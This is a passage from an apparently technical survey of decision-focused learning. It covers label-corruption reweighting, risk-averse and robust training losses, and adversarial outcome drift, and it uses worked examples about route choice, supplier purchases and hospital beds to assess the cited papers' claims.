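| All labels correct | 0.279 | 0.851 | 0.234 | 1.345 |

On the degree-1 grid, five rounds of reweighting undo 39 per cent of the damage from corrupted labels. They undo about 15 per cent for the random linear programs and 51 per cent at degree 4, where the linear model is misspecified. With the neural network, five rounds do worse than equal weights. Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors in the influence estimates build up over rounds when the model is nonlinear. A single round with simpler weights avoids this buildup and gives the best result for the neural network.

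The clean set has to be large enough to give reliable scores. In a test on the grid with 500 training cases, reweighting did worse than equal weights with 5 or 10 clean cases, about the same with 20, and better with 50 or more. With 100 clean cases, reweighting was no better than fitting the clean cases alone when 30 per cent of labels were corrupted, and worse when 50 per cent were.

The theory covers a narrower kind of corruption than the experiments. Zhang and colleagues prove that a corrupted label tends to get a lower score if the corruption pushes its costs towards a different decision, in a direction that also matters for the clean cases. For random noise, they show only that corrupted labels get more extreme positive or negative scores. In the experiments, the method may therefore also have favoured corrupted labels whose errors happened to push decisions the right way.

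It is also unclear how much the focus on decisions contributes. Reweighting by influence on SPO+ came close to the full method for linear models, but both use information about decisions. The main comparison does not include reweighting by ordinary prediction error or outlier-resistant regression, either of which might catch many of the same labels.

The rows for clean cases show that accuracy training can do better when data are scarce. With 100 clean cases, SPO+ had higher regret than least squares at every degree tested, including degrees at which the linear model was misspecified. With the same number of cases, SPO+ did much better than accuracy training in the experiments of Schutte and colleagues. Their problems had 5 features instead of 30, so their models had fewer parameters to estimate. The relation between features and costs was also more strongly curved, which made it more useful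 to place errors where they did not worsen decisions.

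## Does it help to plan for prediction error during training?

Planning for prediction error during training lowers regret in experiments with little data, and it reduces the largest regrets when costs are occasionally extreme. There is little evidence that it helps when conditions change after training, because most of the experiments drew training and test cases from the same distribution.

Caution can also make decisions worse on average. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes on 90 per cent of days, but 60 minutes on the rest because of a railway crossing. Route B takes 24 minutes on average, so always choosing Route A adds 6 minutes on average but saves 30 minutes on the worst days.

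Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases, and the driver sets the level of caution by choosing that fraction. Over the worst 10 per cent of days, A takes 30 minutes and B takes 60, so A is better. Over the worst half of days, B averages 28 minutes and is better. The two routes are equal over the worst 40 per cent.

### Worst-case regret

Yamao, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization*, allow for errors in the recorded costs. They place an uncertainty set U(c) around each record c and train on the largest regret that any costs in the set could produce:

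Worst-case regret(ĉ, c) = max over c′ in U(c) of [c′·x∗(ĉ) − c′·x∗(c′)]

Suppose the records list one supplier's cost as 10, with a possible error of 1, and another's as 9, with a possible error of 4. The highest possible costs are 11 and 13, so a buyer who minimizes the worst-case cost picks the first supplier. But the first supplier could cost up to 6 more than the second (11 against 5), while the second could cost at most 4 more than the first (13 against 9). A buyer who minimizes worst-case regret therefore picks the second supplier.

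The robust-optimization loss of Schutte and colleagues changes only the benchmark it compares the model's decision with. In the method discussed here, the most harmful costs also depend on that decision. Training finds those costs, holds them fixed and computes a gradient as if they were the true ones. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. A second loss, meant for distribution shift, instead uses the worst distribution in an ambiguity set.

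Only the training loss accounts for prediction error, so the trained model still makes one forecast and solves the ordinary problem. By construction, the first loss is an upper bound on a training case's regret as long as the true costs lie inside the set. This bound does not automatically hold for new cases. Yamao and colleagues report lower regret and more stable solutions than with existing robust DFL methods.

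*Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) shows how worst-case regret affects decisions with linear objectives and a Wasserstein ambiguity set. The worst-case expected regret equals the ordinary expected regret plus a term that pulls the decision towards the centre of the feasible region as the ambiguity set grows. An investor with two assets, for example, would move towards an equal split.

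A model that passes one forecast to an ordinary linear optimizer generally can't produce such a split, because the optimizer returns a corner of the feasible region. Training that plans for prediction error can change which corner it returns, but spreading the risk requires solving a different optimization problem at deployment.

### Training through a robust optimizer

Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, use a robust optimizer both during training and afterwards. It assumes that the forecast could be wrong by any vector u of length up to ϑ, and minimizes the highest cost that could result:

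max over ‖u‖ ≤ ϑ of (ĉ + u)·x = ĉ·x + ϑ‖x‖

They prove that varying ϑ gives the same range of decisions as varying γ in a smoother problem:

x_γ(ĉ) = the feasible x that minimizes ĉ·x + (γ/2)‖x‖²

A larger γ makes decisions more cautious. Suppose a firm needs one tonne of a material, and the forecast prices from two suppliers are 4 and 5. With an ordinary optimizer, the firm buys everything from the first supplier. With the robust one and γ = 2, it buys three quarters from the first and a quarter from the second. The firm then pays 4.25 instead of 4 if the forecasts are right, but 7.25 instead of 8 if the first supplier's price turns out to be 8 and the second's stays at 5.

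The training loss, called RSPO (robust SPO), is the regret of this cautious decision:

RSPO(ĉ, c) = c·x_γ(ĉ) − c·x∗(c)

Unlike ordinary regret, this loss can respond to small changes in the forecast. If the first forecast rises from 4 to 4.2, the first supplier's share falls from 75 to 70 per cent, and the loss changes with it.

Practitioners add the same quadratic term to linear programs to obtain gradients, but they usually drop it after training. Tan and colleagues keep it, so the model trains on the decisions it will actually lead to. They go too far in describing the gradient as informative almost everywhere, because the gradient is zero once the forecasts differ by more than γ and the firm buys from only one supplier, as in the earlier two-asset example.

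RSPO is not convex, so Tan and colleagues also derive a convex surrogate, RSPO+. In the version they recommend, it is

RSPO+(ĉ, c) = max over feasible x of [(c − ĉ)·x − (γ/2)‖x‖²] + ĉ·x_γ(c) + (γ/2)‖x_γ(c)‖² − c·x∗(c)

RSPO+ is never lower than RSPO and has a gradient everywhere. Gradient descent on RSPO can start from the minimizer of RSPO+. In a portfolio experiment, this descent lowered test regret at every sample size, and most of the drop came within the first ten iterations.

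The theoretical guarantees concern average cost, even though the optimizer plans for the worst case. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing RSPO leads to the best decision for the average costs, because the model can learn forecasts that offset the effect of planning for the worst case. If the suppliers' average prices are 4 and 5, a model that forecasts 4 and 6 makes the firm buy everything from the first supplier, even with γ = 2.

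RSPO+ does something similar. If prices vary continuously and symmetrically around their averages, it leads the model to forecast 8 and 10, twice the averages. The robust optimizer then buys everything from the first supplier as long as γ is at most 2. With γ = 4, it would still buy a quarter from the second supplier, and the firm would lose 0.25 on average however much data it had. Tan and colleagues show how to compute this threshold when the feasible region has flat sides, but the threshold depends on the average costs, which the firm has to estimate.

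Tan and colleagues conclude that people with little data should seek more robust decisions. For RSPO, the bound on the gap between the trained model and the best one in its class shrinks at a rate of 1/√n for n training cases, and the part of the bound that depends on the model's complexity is proportional to 1/γ. For RSPO+, the general rate is slower, n^(−1/4), and γ must stay below the threshold.

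Tests of RSPO+ used simulated data and linear models to plan shipments from suppliers to customers and to choose portfolios. They compared it with least squares, SPO+, and a version of SPO+ that adds the robust optimizer only after training. In the shipping problem with 100 links, RSPO+ had the lowest median regret with 80 to 140 records and was about level with the best method at 160. With 80 records, its advantage grew as the true costs became more nonlinear, but it had no advantage when they were linear. In portfolios with nonlinear returns, RSPO+ had no clear lead with 40 records but led with 60 or more.

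Most of the shipping tests used 80 records and 60 features. Because 30 per cent of the records were used to choose settings, only 56 were left to fit the model, fewer than the number of features. A method that limits overfitting has a large advantage here. RSPO+'s lead was also widest at the lower noise levels, which suggests that protection against unpredictable costs was not its main benefit.

Tan and colleagues mention distribution shift as a reason for using their method, but each test set came from the same process as its training set. They also did not combine least squares with the robust optimizer, so the experiments don't show whether a model trained for accuracy would gain as much from cautious decisions.

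### Planning for generated scenarios

*Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single forecast with many cost scenarios, which a generative model produces from the current features. The optimizer then minimizes the CVaR of cost, which is the average cost over the worst fraction of these scenarios. The user chooses that fraction, from 1 (all scenarios) to close to 0 (only the very worst).

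Training combines decision quality with realism:

Loss = β · (CVaR of regret) + (misfit between scenarios and data)

Regret here compares the chosen decision with the best one for the whole distribution of costs, not with the best one in hindsight for each outcome. Computing it requires that distribution, but each record contains only one outcome, so Wang and colleagues fit a second generative model to the data, hold it fixed, and use it in place of the true distribution. They prove that the resulting error in the loss is at most proportional to the average Wasserstein distance between that model's distribution and the true one.

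Another theorem gives an upper limit on how much lower Gen-DFL's regret could be than that of methods that make a single forecast. The limit rises when costs vary more or the planner looks at a smaller tail. Because it is only an upper limit, it does not prove that Gen-DFL's regret is lower.

The main experiments used noisy simulated data and two problems based on real data. The table gives average relative regret for some of them. "Robust layer" refers to an earlier decision-focused method that solves a distributionally robust problem:

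| Problem | Accuracy-trained | SPO+ | Robust layer | Gen-DFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, degree 8 | 16.2% | 7.0% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| Knapsack, degree 6 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| Knapsack, degree 8 | 21.1% | 22.9% | 21.5% | 19.3% |
| Shortest path, degree 2 | 10.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortest path, degree 8 | 45.8% | 81.8% | 39.8% | 13.4% |
| Electricity scheduling | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
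| Hospital beds | 18.5% | 17.9% | 16.4% | 16.9% |

Gen-DFL had the lowest regret in 12 of 14 settings, although its lead on the knapsack problems was within the reported margins of error. For the two problems with real data, Wang and colleagues measured regret under a distribution fitted to that data, so those results also depend on how well the distribution fits.

This comparison gives little evidence about caution because it set the worst fraction to 1, which measures only average performance. In the linear knapsack and shortest-path problems, the best decision then depends only on the average costs, so scenarios have no inherent advantage over one good forecast. The gains on those problems must have another source, such as Gen-DFL's more flexible model. The baselines may also have been weak. SPO+ did much worse than accuracy training on the most curved shortest-path problem, while Lee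 and colleagues found the opposite on their road grid.

Better evidence comes from portfolio tests in which Wang and colleagues varied the fraction of worst outcomes considered. Models trained on the worst half of outcomes made better decisions in bad outcomes than models trained on all of them, and the gap widened as the evaluation covered a smaller share of the worst outcomes. A generator trained only to match the data had the highest regret at every risk level, even though it used the same cautious optimizer, so decision-focused training reduced regret beyond what cautious optimization achieved alone. As in the main comparison, the data distribution did not change between training and testing.

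Gen-DFL also needs more computation for each decision, because the optimizer has to consider many scenarios. Increasing the number of scenarios from 200 to 800 improved decisions at every risk level. With 200 scenarios, a plan for the worst 5 per cent uses only 10 of them.

### Training on the largest regrets

Mandi and colleagues avoid this extra work by accounting for prediction error only during training. Their method, RESTRO, minimizes the CVaR of regret, with regret measured in hindsight. Once deployed, the model makes a single forecast and solves the ordinary optimization problem.

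Large regrets do not always occur on the days with the largest costs. Suppose route A still takes 30 minutes, but route B is replaced by a tunnel route that takes 5 minutes on the 10 per cent of days when the tunnel is open and 40 minutes on the rest. Over the worst 10 per cent of days, A takes 30 minutes and the tunnel route takes 40. But A's largest regret is 25 minutes, on days when the tunnel is open, while the tunnel route's largest regret is 10 minutes. Minimizing the CVaR of regret therefore selects the tunnel route.

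This kind of caution would not suit an ambulance service. The tunnel route takes 36.5 minutes on average and is slower than A on average, on most days and in the worst case. It is better only at avoiding missed opportunities. That may suit a fund manager whom clients compare with the best-performing fund, but someone worried about late ambulances should minimize the CVaR of travel time.

RESTRO works by giving more weight to training cases with a high loss, usually SPO+. In each small batch of cases, it finds the threshold η that separates the worst 10 per cent from the rest, then multiplies each case's gradient by

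weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(loss/η − 1)))

With β = 10, a case at the threshold has a weight of 0.5. A case with a loss 50 per cent higher has a weight of 0.99, and one with a loss 50 per cent lower has a weight of less than 0.01. A small β makes the weights nearly equal, which brings the method back to ordinary SPO+.

Mandi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the CVaR of regret on new cases is at most the training objective plus an error term. Focusing on the worst 10 per cent multiplies the error term by ten. The proof assumes that new cases come from the training distribution and that the threshold is computed exactly on all the data, rather than on batches as in practice.

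They tested RESTRO on standard simulated problems and on versions with long-tailed costs. In the long-tailed shortest-path problem, some roads cost a tenth of their usual amount in 80 per cent of cases and three times as much in the rest. The table gives the average regret in the worst 10 per cent of test cases, in each problem's own units:

| Problem | Costs | Accuracy (MSE) | SPO+ | RESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
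| Shortest path | Standard | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Shortest path | Long-tailed | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack | Standard | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Knapsack | Long-tailed | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |
| Portfolio | Long-tailed | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Electricity scheduling | Original | 166,331 | 159,213 | 157,177 |
| Electricity scheduling | Long-tailed | 242,105 | 238,958 | 227,849 |

With long-tailed costs, RESTRO cuts the worst regrets of SPO+ by more than half on the shortest-path and knapsack problems. Accuracy training provides much of the same benefit. RESTRO's lead over the accuracy-trained model is about 25 per cent on the knapsack problem, and on the shortest-path problem it is smaller than the variation between random seeds.

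Part of the problem with SPO+ may be that these costs are asymmetric, rather than that they are risky. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that SPO+ leads to the best average decision when costs vary symmetrically. Suppose one road costs 0.1 on 80 per cent of days and 3 on the rest, an average of 0.68, while another always costs 0.5. The expected SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts that the first road is cheaper by 0.2, so the driver takes the first road, which is worse both on average and in the worst case. A model trained for accuracy would predict 0.68 and 0.5, and the driver would take the second road.

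Mandi and colleagues state that SPO+ has low average regret on the long-tailed data, but their results tables cover only the worst 10 per cent. It is therefore unclear how much RESTRO's conservative approach increases average regret. Both the training and test data had long tails, so the experiment shows how the methods handle rare events similar to those seen in training, not new kinds.

### Choosing how much caution to use

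Tan and colleagues treat γ as the decision maker's attitude to risk in their theory, but in their experiments they choose it from five values between 0.000001 and 10, using regret on validation data. Mandi and colleagues fix the worst fraction at 10 per cent and tune only β. On the standard shortest-path and knapsack problems, the tuned values were mostly small, so RESTRO behaved much like SPO+. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) varies the amount of caution from case to case by using a model to set the radius of the ambiguity set from the current features.

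Too little caution leaves the decision exposed to errors larger than the planner allowed for, while too much pulls it towards the centre of the feasible region even when the forecast contains useful information. Training on a very small tail also leaves few cases to learn from. RESTRO used batches of 32 cases for the long-tailed knapsack, and the worst 10 per cent of a batch that size is only about three cases.

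As with the budget in 3D-Learning, data from one period may not show how much caution the next one needs. In the railway example, if the crossing delays traffic on 10 per cent of days while the records are collected, route B looks better, at 24 minutes on average. If delays later occur on 30 per cent of days, B's average rises to 32 minutes and the cautious choice, A, becomes better even on average. The driver could not see this change in the old records and would have to allow for it in advance. Allowing for the wrong change can lead to a worse choice. If roadworks double the time on route A while delays at the crossing stay at 10 per cent of days, the cautious driver spends 60 minutes on a trip that takes 24 on average by route B.

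## What if an adversary shifts the outcomes at decision time?

Ordinary decision-focused training can protect decisions against the most harmful shift in outcomes better than accuracy training does, even when the accuracy training accounts for the shift. Johnson-Yu and colleagues found this in two of the four problems where they compared the two. Accounting for the shift in decision-focused training as well helped further when the shift was large. Their theorems do not explain the main result, because they assume perfect models, for which ordinary decision-focused training and accuracy training give the same forecasts.

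When Johnson-Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) first outlined the project in *Modeling Robustness in Decision-Focused Learning as a Stackelberg Game*, they knew of no work that had compared the two approaches' robustness. Their adversary represents worst-case natural label drift. The training records are correct, and only the outcomes change after training.

### The adversary and the two robust methods

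Let f(x, y) be the quality of decision x when the true outcome is y, with higher values better. As before, x∗(ŷ) is the optimizer's decision for the forecast ŷ. The adversary knows both the decision and the true outcome. It then adds the drift ε that does the most harm, within a budget r:

ε∗ = the ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ r that minimizes f(x∗(ŷ), y + ε)

If there are many outcomes, such as stock prices, r limits the length of the vector of changes. The adversary can put the whole change into one stock's price or spread it over all of them.

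Robust DFL trains the model for the quality that remains after the drift:

Maximize Σ f(x∗(ŷ), y + ε∗)

Robust two-stage training aims for accuracy, but measures it against the drifted outcomes:

Minimize Σ ‖ŷ − (y + ε∗)‖²

The adversary attacks the decision in both methods. Johnson-Yu and colleagues considered a two-stage version in which the adversary would maximize the prediction error instead, but rejected it because it would disconnect training from the decision problem.

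Each method amounts to a Stackelberg game in which the learner, as leader, commits to a model and the adversary, as follower, sees it before responding. In Robust DFL, the game is zero-sum because the adversary gains exactly what the learner loses. In robust two-stage training, by contrast, the learner tries to minimize prediction error while the adversary tries to cause a bad decision.

Robust DFL repeats four steps for every training case:

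1. The model forecasts ŷ from the features.
2. The optimizer returns x∗(ŷ).
3. A search looks for the drift that most harms this decision.
4. The model's parameters move in the direction that improves the decision under that drift.

Step 3 searches by projected gradient descent, which changes the drift a little at a time to lower the decision's quality and shortens the drift whenever it exceeds the budget. The search can miss the worst drift, so Johnson-Yu and colleagues start it from several points. Robust two-stage training shares the first three steps and then moves the forecast towards the drifted outcome. It doesn't need to differentiate through the optimizer, but it loses much of the convenience of ordinary accuracy training because it must solve the optimization problem for every training case.

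### When it pays to anticipate drift

Suppose a hospital expects to need 10 beds, but demand can drift by up to 2 in either direction. Each missing bed costs 3 and each spare bed costs 1. If the hospital orders 10 beds, the worst case is a demand of 12, which costs 6. If it orders 11, the worst-case cost is 3, whether demand rises to 12 and leaves one patient without a bed or falls to 8 and leaves three beds empty. If demand stays at 10, ordering 11 costs 1 for the spare bed, while ordering 10 costs nothing.

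With a cost of m for a missing bed and s for a spare one, the order with the lowest worst-case cost exceeds expected demand by

r · (m − s)/(m + s)

If the two costs are equal, this is zero. Any order other than 10 then raises the worst-case cost, so the hospital gains nothing by anticipating drift.

Johnson-Yu and colleagues call a problem r-defendable at y if some forecast leads to a decision with a better worst case than the decision based on y itself:

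min over ‖ε‖ ≤ r of f(x∗(ŷ), y + ε) > min over ‖ε‖ ≤ r of f(x∗(y), y + ε)

If quality is the negative of cost, the bed example meets this condition with a forecast of 11, because −3 is greater than −6.

A hospital could also arrive at 11 beds without considering an adversary. If demand were spread evenly between 8 and 12, the newsvendor rule that Liu describes would set the order at 11, the 75 per cent quantile of demand. Ordinary DFL can learn such a margin from the scatter in its training data. This matters for the experiments but not for the theorems, which assume that the model has no scatter left to learn from.

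### What the theorems establish

Both theorems assume a perfectly expressive model, which can give any forecast for each case independently of the others. Such a model forecasts the true outcome y under both ordinary accuracy training and ordinary DFL, so any difference between the methods must come from how they prepare for drift.

Theorem 1 gives a necessary condition for preparation to help. If a problem is r-defendable at y, the set of most harmful drifts against x∗(y) cannot be the set of all drifts of length r, so the harm must depend on the drift's direction. With 10 beds, for example, a rise of 2 in demand causes a loss of 6, while a fall of 2 causes a loss of only 2. Johnson-Yu and colleagues add that if all drifts of length r are equally harmful, the ordinary and robust versions of both approaches have the same solution.

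The proof assumes that the quality of a fixed decision is quasiconvex in the outcome, meaning that an outcome between two others is never better for that decision than both of them. The bed example violates this assumption, because 10 beds are best for a demand of exactly 10 and worse on either side. Without the assumption, the theorem can fail. Suppose each missing or spare bed costs 1, and the hospital can either order 10 beds or sign a flexible contract that costs 1 whatever the demand. If it expects a demand of 10, it orders the beds, and a drift of 2 in either direction costs it 2. A forecast of 12 would make it sign the contract, which limits its worst-case cost to 1, so the problem is defendable even though both directions do equal harm.

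The claim that the solution of Robust DFL is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither side would gain by changing its move alone, relies on the same assumption. The bed example has no such pair. If the adversary fixed demand at 12, the hospital would want 12 beds rather than 11, and the adversary would then prefer a demand of 8. Ordering 11 is still the best move for a hospital that has to go first, so the training method makes sense without the equilibrium.

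Theorem 2 compares the two robust methods. It uses what Johnson-Yu and colleagues call decision quality regret:

Reg(ŷ, y; r) = f(x∗(y), y) − min over ‖ε‖ ≤ r of f(x∗(ŷ), y + ε)

Unlike ordinary regret, this measure compares the decision after the drift with the best decision before it, so it includes losses that nobody could have avoided. In the bed example, even the best order has a regret of 3.

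Let L be the most that quality can change when the outcome changes by one unit, and let ŷ be the forecast of the robust two-stage model. The theorem states that

0 ≤ Reg(Robust DFL) ≤ Reg(robust two-stage) ≤ 2L‖ŷ − y‖ + Lr

The ranking in the middle follows almost directly from the definitions. Robust DFL searches all possible forecasts, including the robust two-stage forecast, for the one with the lowest Reg, so no other way of choosing a forecast can achieve a lower Reg.

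The upper bound holds for any forecast ŷ, however it was produced. Evaluating the decision x∗(y) under ŷ instead of y changes its quality by at most L‖ŷ − y‖. Under ŷ, the decision x∗(ŷ) is at least as good as x∗(y). Evaluating x∗(ŷ) under the drifted outcome instead of ŷ changes its quality by at most L‖ŷ − y‖ + Lr. Adding the two changes gives the bound, 2L‖ŷ − y‖ + Lr.

The bound is little help in choosing a forecast. In the bed example L is 3, so the bound is 6 for a forecast of 10 and 12 for a forecast of 11, but the actual regrets are 6 and 3. The hospital should therefore avoid an exact forecast here, even though an exact forecast has the lowest bound.

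Johnson-Yu and colleagues also argue that Robust DFL can be strictly better than the robust two-stage method. In their proof, they claim that the robust two-stage model forecasts y because any other forecast would lead to a stronger attack and increase the error. This is wrong in the bed example. At a forecast of 10, the adversary raises demand to 12 and the squared error is 4. As the forecast rises towards 11, the adversary still chooses 12, and the error falls towards 1. Beyond 11, the adversary switches to a demand of 8 and the error jumps above 9. Robust two-stage training therefore ends up at about 11, and both methods lead to the same number of beds being ordered. The asymmetric function used in the proof has the same structure.

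Other problems do have a strict gap. Suppose the supplier delivers beds only in pairs. Ordering 12 has a worst-case cost of 4, compared with 6 for ordering 10, so Robust DFL leads to an order of 12. The optimizer orders 12 only if the forecast exceeds 10.5. Above that, the adversary lowers demand to 8, which makes the squared error at least 6.25. Just below 10.5, the adversary raises demand to 12, and the squared error is only about 2.25. The robust two-stage model therefore forecasts just below 10.5, and the hospital orders 10 beds, with a worst-case cost of 6 rather than 4.

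### The four experiments

Johnson-Yu and colleagues used models that could not fit the data perfectly. They trained each of the four methods with 30 random seeds and averaged the decision quality on test cases after the worst drift. The robust methods had the same budget in training as in the test.

| Problem | What the model forecasts | Decision | Result under drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds | Demand | Number of beds | Both decision-focused methods beat both two-stage methods; Robust DFL is best at high drift |
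| Top resource | Utility of each resource | Which resource to pick | Both decision-focused methods beat both two-stage methods; Robust DFL varies less than ordinary DFL |
| Portfolio | Stock prices | Shares of the budget | Both robust methods beat the ordinary ones, Robust DFL by more |
| Advertising | Click rates | Which websites to use | All four are similar, with ordinary DFL slightly ahead of ordinary accuracy training |

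The decision-focused models had larger prediction errors than the two-stage models in all four problems. Johnson-Yu and colleagues classify the bed and resource problems as asymmetric and the other two as symmetric. In the asymmetric problems, ordinary DFL did much better than even the robust two-stage method, which they call "notable and surprising". They suggest that effort on such problems may be better spent on ordinary DFL than on making two-stage training robust.

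**Hospital beds.** With d for supply minus demand, the quality of a decision in the bed problem is

f = 1/(1 + e^(−2(d + 2.73))) − 1/(0.91 · (1 + 25e^(−(d + 2.73)/6)))

This is 0.93 when supply matches demand and 0.90 with three spare beds, but only 0.33 with three beds missing. For a hospital that knows demand exactly before the drift, the formula gives these values:

| Drift budget r | Worst quality, no extra beds | Best number of extra beds | Worst quality with them | Quality with them if nothing drifts |
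|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.3 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 3.1 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

A margin of one or two spare beds does almost no harm here and prevents most of the damage. Both decision-focused methods learned to overestimate demand. Overestimating helped ordinary DFL even without drift, because its forecasts were sometimes too low and a shortage does far more harm than a surplus. The resulting margin also absorbs small drifts, but it does not grow with the budget because ordinary DFL is trained without drift. This is consistent with Robust DFL doing significantly better at budgets of 3, 4 and 5 (p < 0.01, p < 0.0001 and p < 0.00001, respectively).

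Like the tests of Odece, this comparison leaves out an accuracy-trained model with a safety margin, which here would be a fixed number of extra beds chosen using past data. It is therefore hard to know how much of the advantage requires decision-focused training.

In the top-resource problem, drift probably has little effect on how methods rank. If the quality of a decision is the utility of the single resource picked, the worst drift uses the whole budget to lower that utility by r, whichever resource the model picks. Every method loses the same amount, so the gaps between them are the same as without drift. The problem is asymmetric but not defendable, which shows that the condition in Theorem 1 is not sufficient.

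The decision-focused methods lead here for a more familiar reason, misspecification. The true utility is 10z³ − 6.5z, where z is a feature of the resource, but the model is linear. If z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the least-squares line slopes downwards, so the accuracy-trained model picks the resource with the lowest z, whose utility can be as low as −3.5. A model with any upward slope picks the resource with the highest z, whose utility can reach 3.5.

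Robust DFL gave less variable results than ordinary DFL at budgets of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 (all p < 0.00001). No choice of resource reduces the harm from drift, so the lower variability presumably comes from an effect on training.

**Portfolio.** Johnson-Yu and colleagues did not expect robust training to help in the portfolio problem, which they class as symmetric because its risk penalty is symmetric. They attribute the gain to the limits of the model. But the problem does not meet their own condition for symmetry. The quality of a portfolio is

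f = x·y − 0.1‖x‖²

The worst drift lowers each stock's value in proportion to how much of it the investor holds, which reduces quality by r‖x‖. Like the robust optimizer of Tan and colleagues, this penalty favours spreading the money across stocks.

Suppose two stocks are worth 3 and 2, and the drift budget is 2. The ordinary optimizer puts everything into the first stock, which gives a quality of 2.9 without drift and 0.9 after the worst drift. Putting only two thirds in the first stock gives 2.61 and 1.12. The problem is therefore defendable, and a perfectly expressive model would also gain from robust training.

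Robust two-stage training can find nearly the same portfolio. If the model forecasts 1.20 and 1.13, the optimizer puts about 67 per cent into the first stock, and the worst drift against that split lowers the true values to match the forecasts, so the prediction error is zero. This may be why both robust methods improved on their ordinary versions, and why the robust two-stage model had a lower prediction error than the ordinary one.

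The fourth problem, advertising, isn't symmetric in the required sense either, because higher click rates cannot hurt a campaign. The similar results of the four methods therefore only weakly support the theory. Johnson-Yu and colleagues note that a choice among separate websites is hard to differentiate through, which makes the problem particularly difficult for Robust DFL. This could have hidden an advantage of Robust DFL.

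### Preparing for the wrong amount of drift

Outside an experiment, nobody tells the hospital how far demand will drift. In the bed example, the best orders for budgets of 0, 2 and 4 are 10, 11 and 12 beds. Their worst-case costs depend on the drift that is actually possible:

| Order | No drift | Drift up to 2 | Drift up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 beds | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 11 beds | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 12 beds | 2 | 4 | 6 |

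If a hospital prepares for a drift of 4 when only 2 is possible, its worst-case loss is 1 higher than necessary. If it prepares for 2 and faces 4, the loss is 3 higher. Overestimating the possible drift is safer here because a spare bed adds less to the loss than a missing one.

In an appendix, Johnson-Yu and colleagues test the two robust methods with different budgets in training and in use. Robust DFL did better than robust two-stage training in more of the combinations, and its lead was clearer when the two budgets were close. It did worse in some cases where it was trained for drift that did not occur. The comparison leaves out ordinary DFL, so it does not show when a decision-focused model would do better without robust training.

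A planner can avoid committing to a single budget by changing the decision rule. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, consider forecasts that are usually accurate but come with no useful limit on their error, as is typical of modern machine learning. The only error limit that theory can guarantee may be so large that a decision made robust to it guards against almost every outcome but has a very weak performance guarantee. For every possible size of error, their method compares a decision's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost that any decision could achieve. It then chooses the decision whose largest gap is smallest. In the table, the gaps are 0, 3 and 6 for 10 beds; 1, 0 and 3 for 11; and 2, 1 and 0 for 12, so the method would choose 12. It takes the forecast as given and could be used with either kind of model.

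Another option is to train on ordinary and worst cases together. Xu, Wang and Teng (2024), in *E2E-AT*, do this for changes in the inputs and in parts of the optimization problem that the model does not forecast, such as the production costs of power stations. Their loss is

α · (loss without changes) + (1 − α) · (loss under the worst change)

In the bed example with a budget of 2, this would give 11 beds for any α below 0.75 and 10 beds above it. A planner who gives the ordinary case twice the weight of the worst case would still buy the 11th bed.

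### Opponents who respond to the decision

Later work has extended the idea of an adversary more than it has retested the original result. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* cites the study as related work, but its attacks change the model's inputs rather than the outcomes. Yamao and colleagues' worst-case losses guard against shifts in costs at deployment, but they measure regret instead of the remaining decision quality.

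The closest related work is *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026), in which an opponent raises the costs of some roads in a traveller's network. The traveller's model trains on costs that already include this interference. For each case, the training loss is averaged over a given set of interference scenarios, whereas Robust DFL searches for a new worst drift whenever the forecast changes. A less focused way of selecting scenarios behaved more like ordinary DFL, while adversarial selection could be more effective.

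Real opponents may be unable to change the outcome but know it better than the decision maker does. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranger who forecasts where elephants are and plans patrols accordingly. The poachers know the elephants' true locations and see the patrol plan before choosing where to strike. The ranger's forecast doesn't affect where the elephants are, but it determines the plan that the poachers respond to.

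In such games a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse result, and in some even a perfect forecast is not the best one. For example, suppose two firms compete in a market where the price equals 12 minus their total output, and production is free. If both firms know this, each produces 4 units in equilibrium and earns 16. Now suppose the first firm wrongly believes that the price is 18 minus total output. It commits to 6 units, the equilibrium output for that market. Its rival, which knows the true formula, responds by cutting production to 3. The price is then 3, and the mistaken firm earns 18 instead of 16.

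The mistake helps the firm because it commits the firm to an aggressive plan that it would not have chosen using the equilibrium calculation. If the firm had planned for the rival's response when choosing its output, it would have picked 6 units with a correct forecast. Similarly, when a ranger moves first and plans for the poachers' response, no false forecast can lead to a better outcome than a correct one, leaving ties aside.

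Small forecast errors can still be costly for the ranger, because a slight change in the patrols may send the poachers somewhere else. Handina and colleagues prove that in one class of games with N actions per player, a randomly chosen strategy lies within c/N of a point where the opponent's best response changes, with probability at least

1 − (1 − c√2/N)^(N−1)

For c = ½, this rises towards about 51 per cent as N grows. The result covers how often the response can change, but not how much loss the change causes.

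Handina and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on games about conserving wildlife and protecting infrastructure. Training through the whole game led to better results than forecasting first and planning afterwards, despite larger prediction errors. This agrees with Johnson-Yu and colleagues' finding for hospital beds, but it tests a different ability, because the poachers exploit the ranger's ignorance of the present state, whereas label drift changes the state itself.

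## How do attacks on inputs and training data affect these models?

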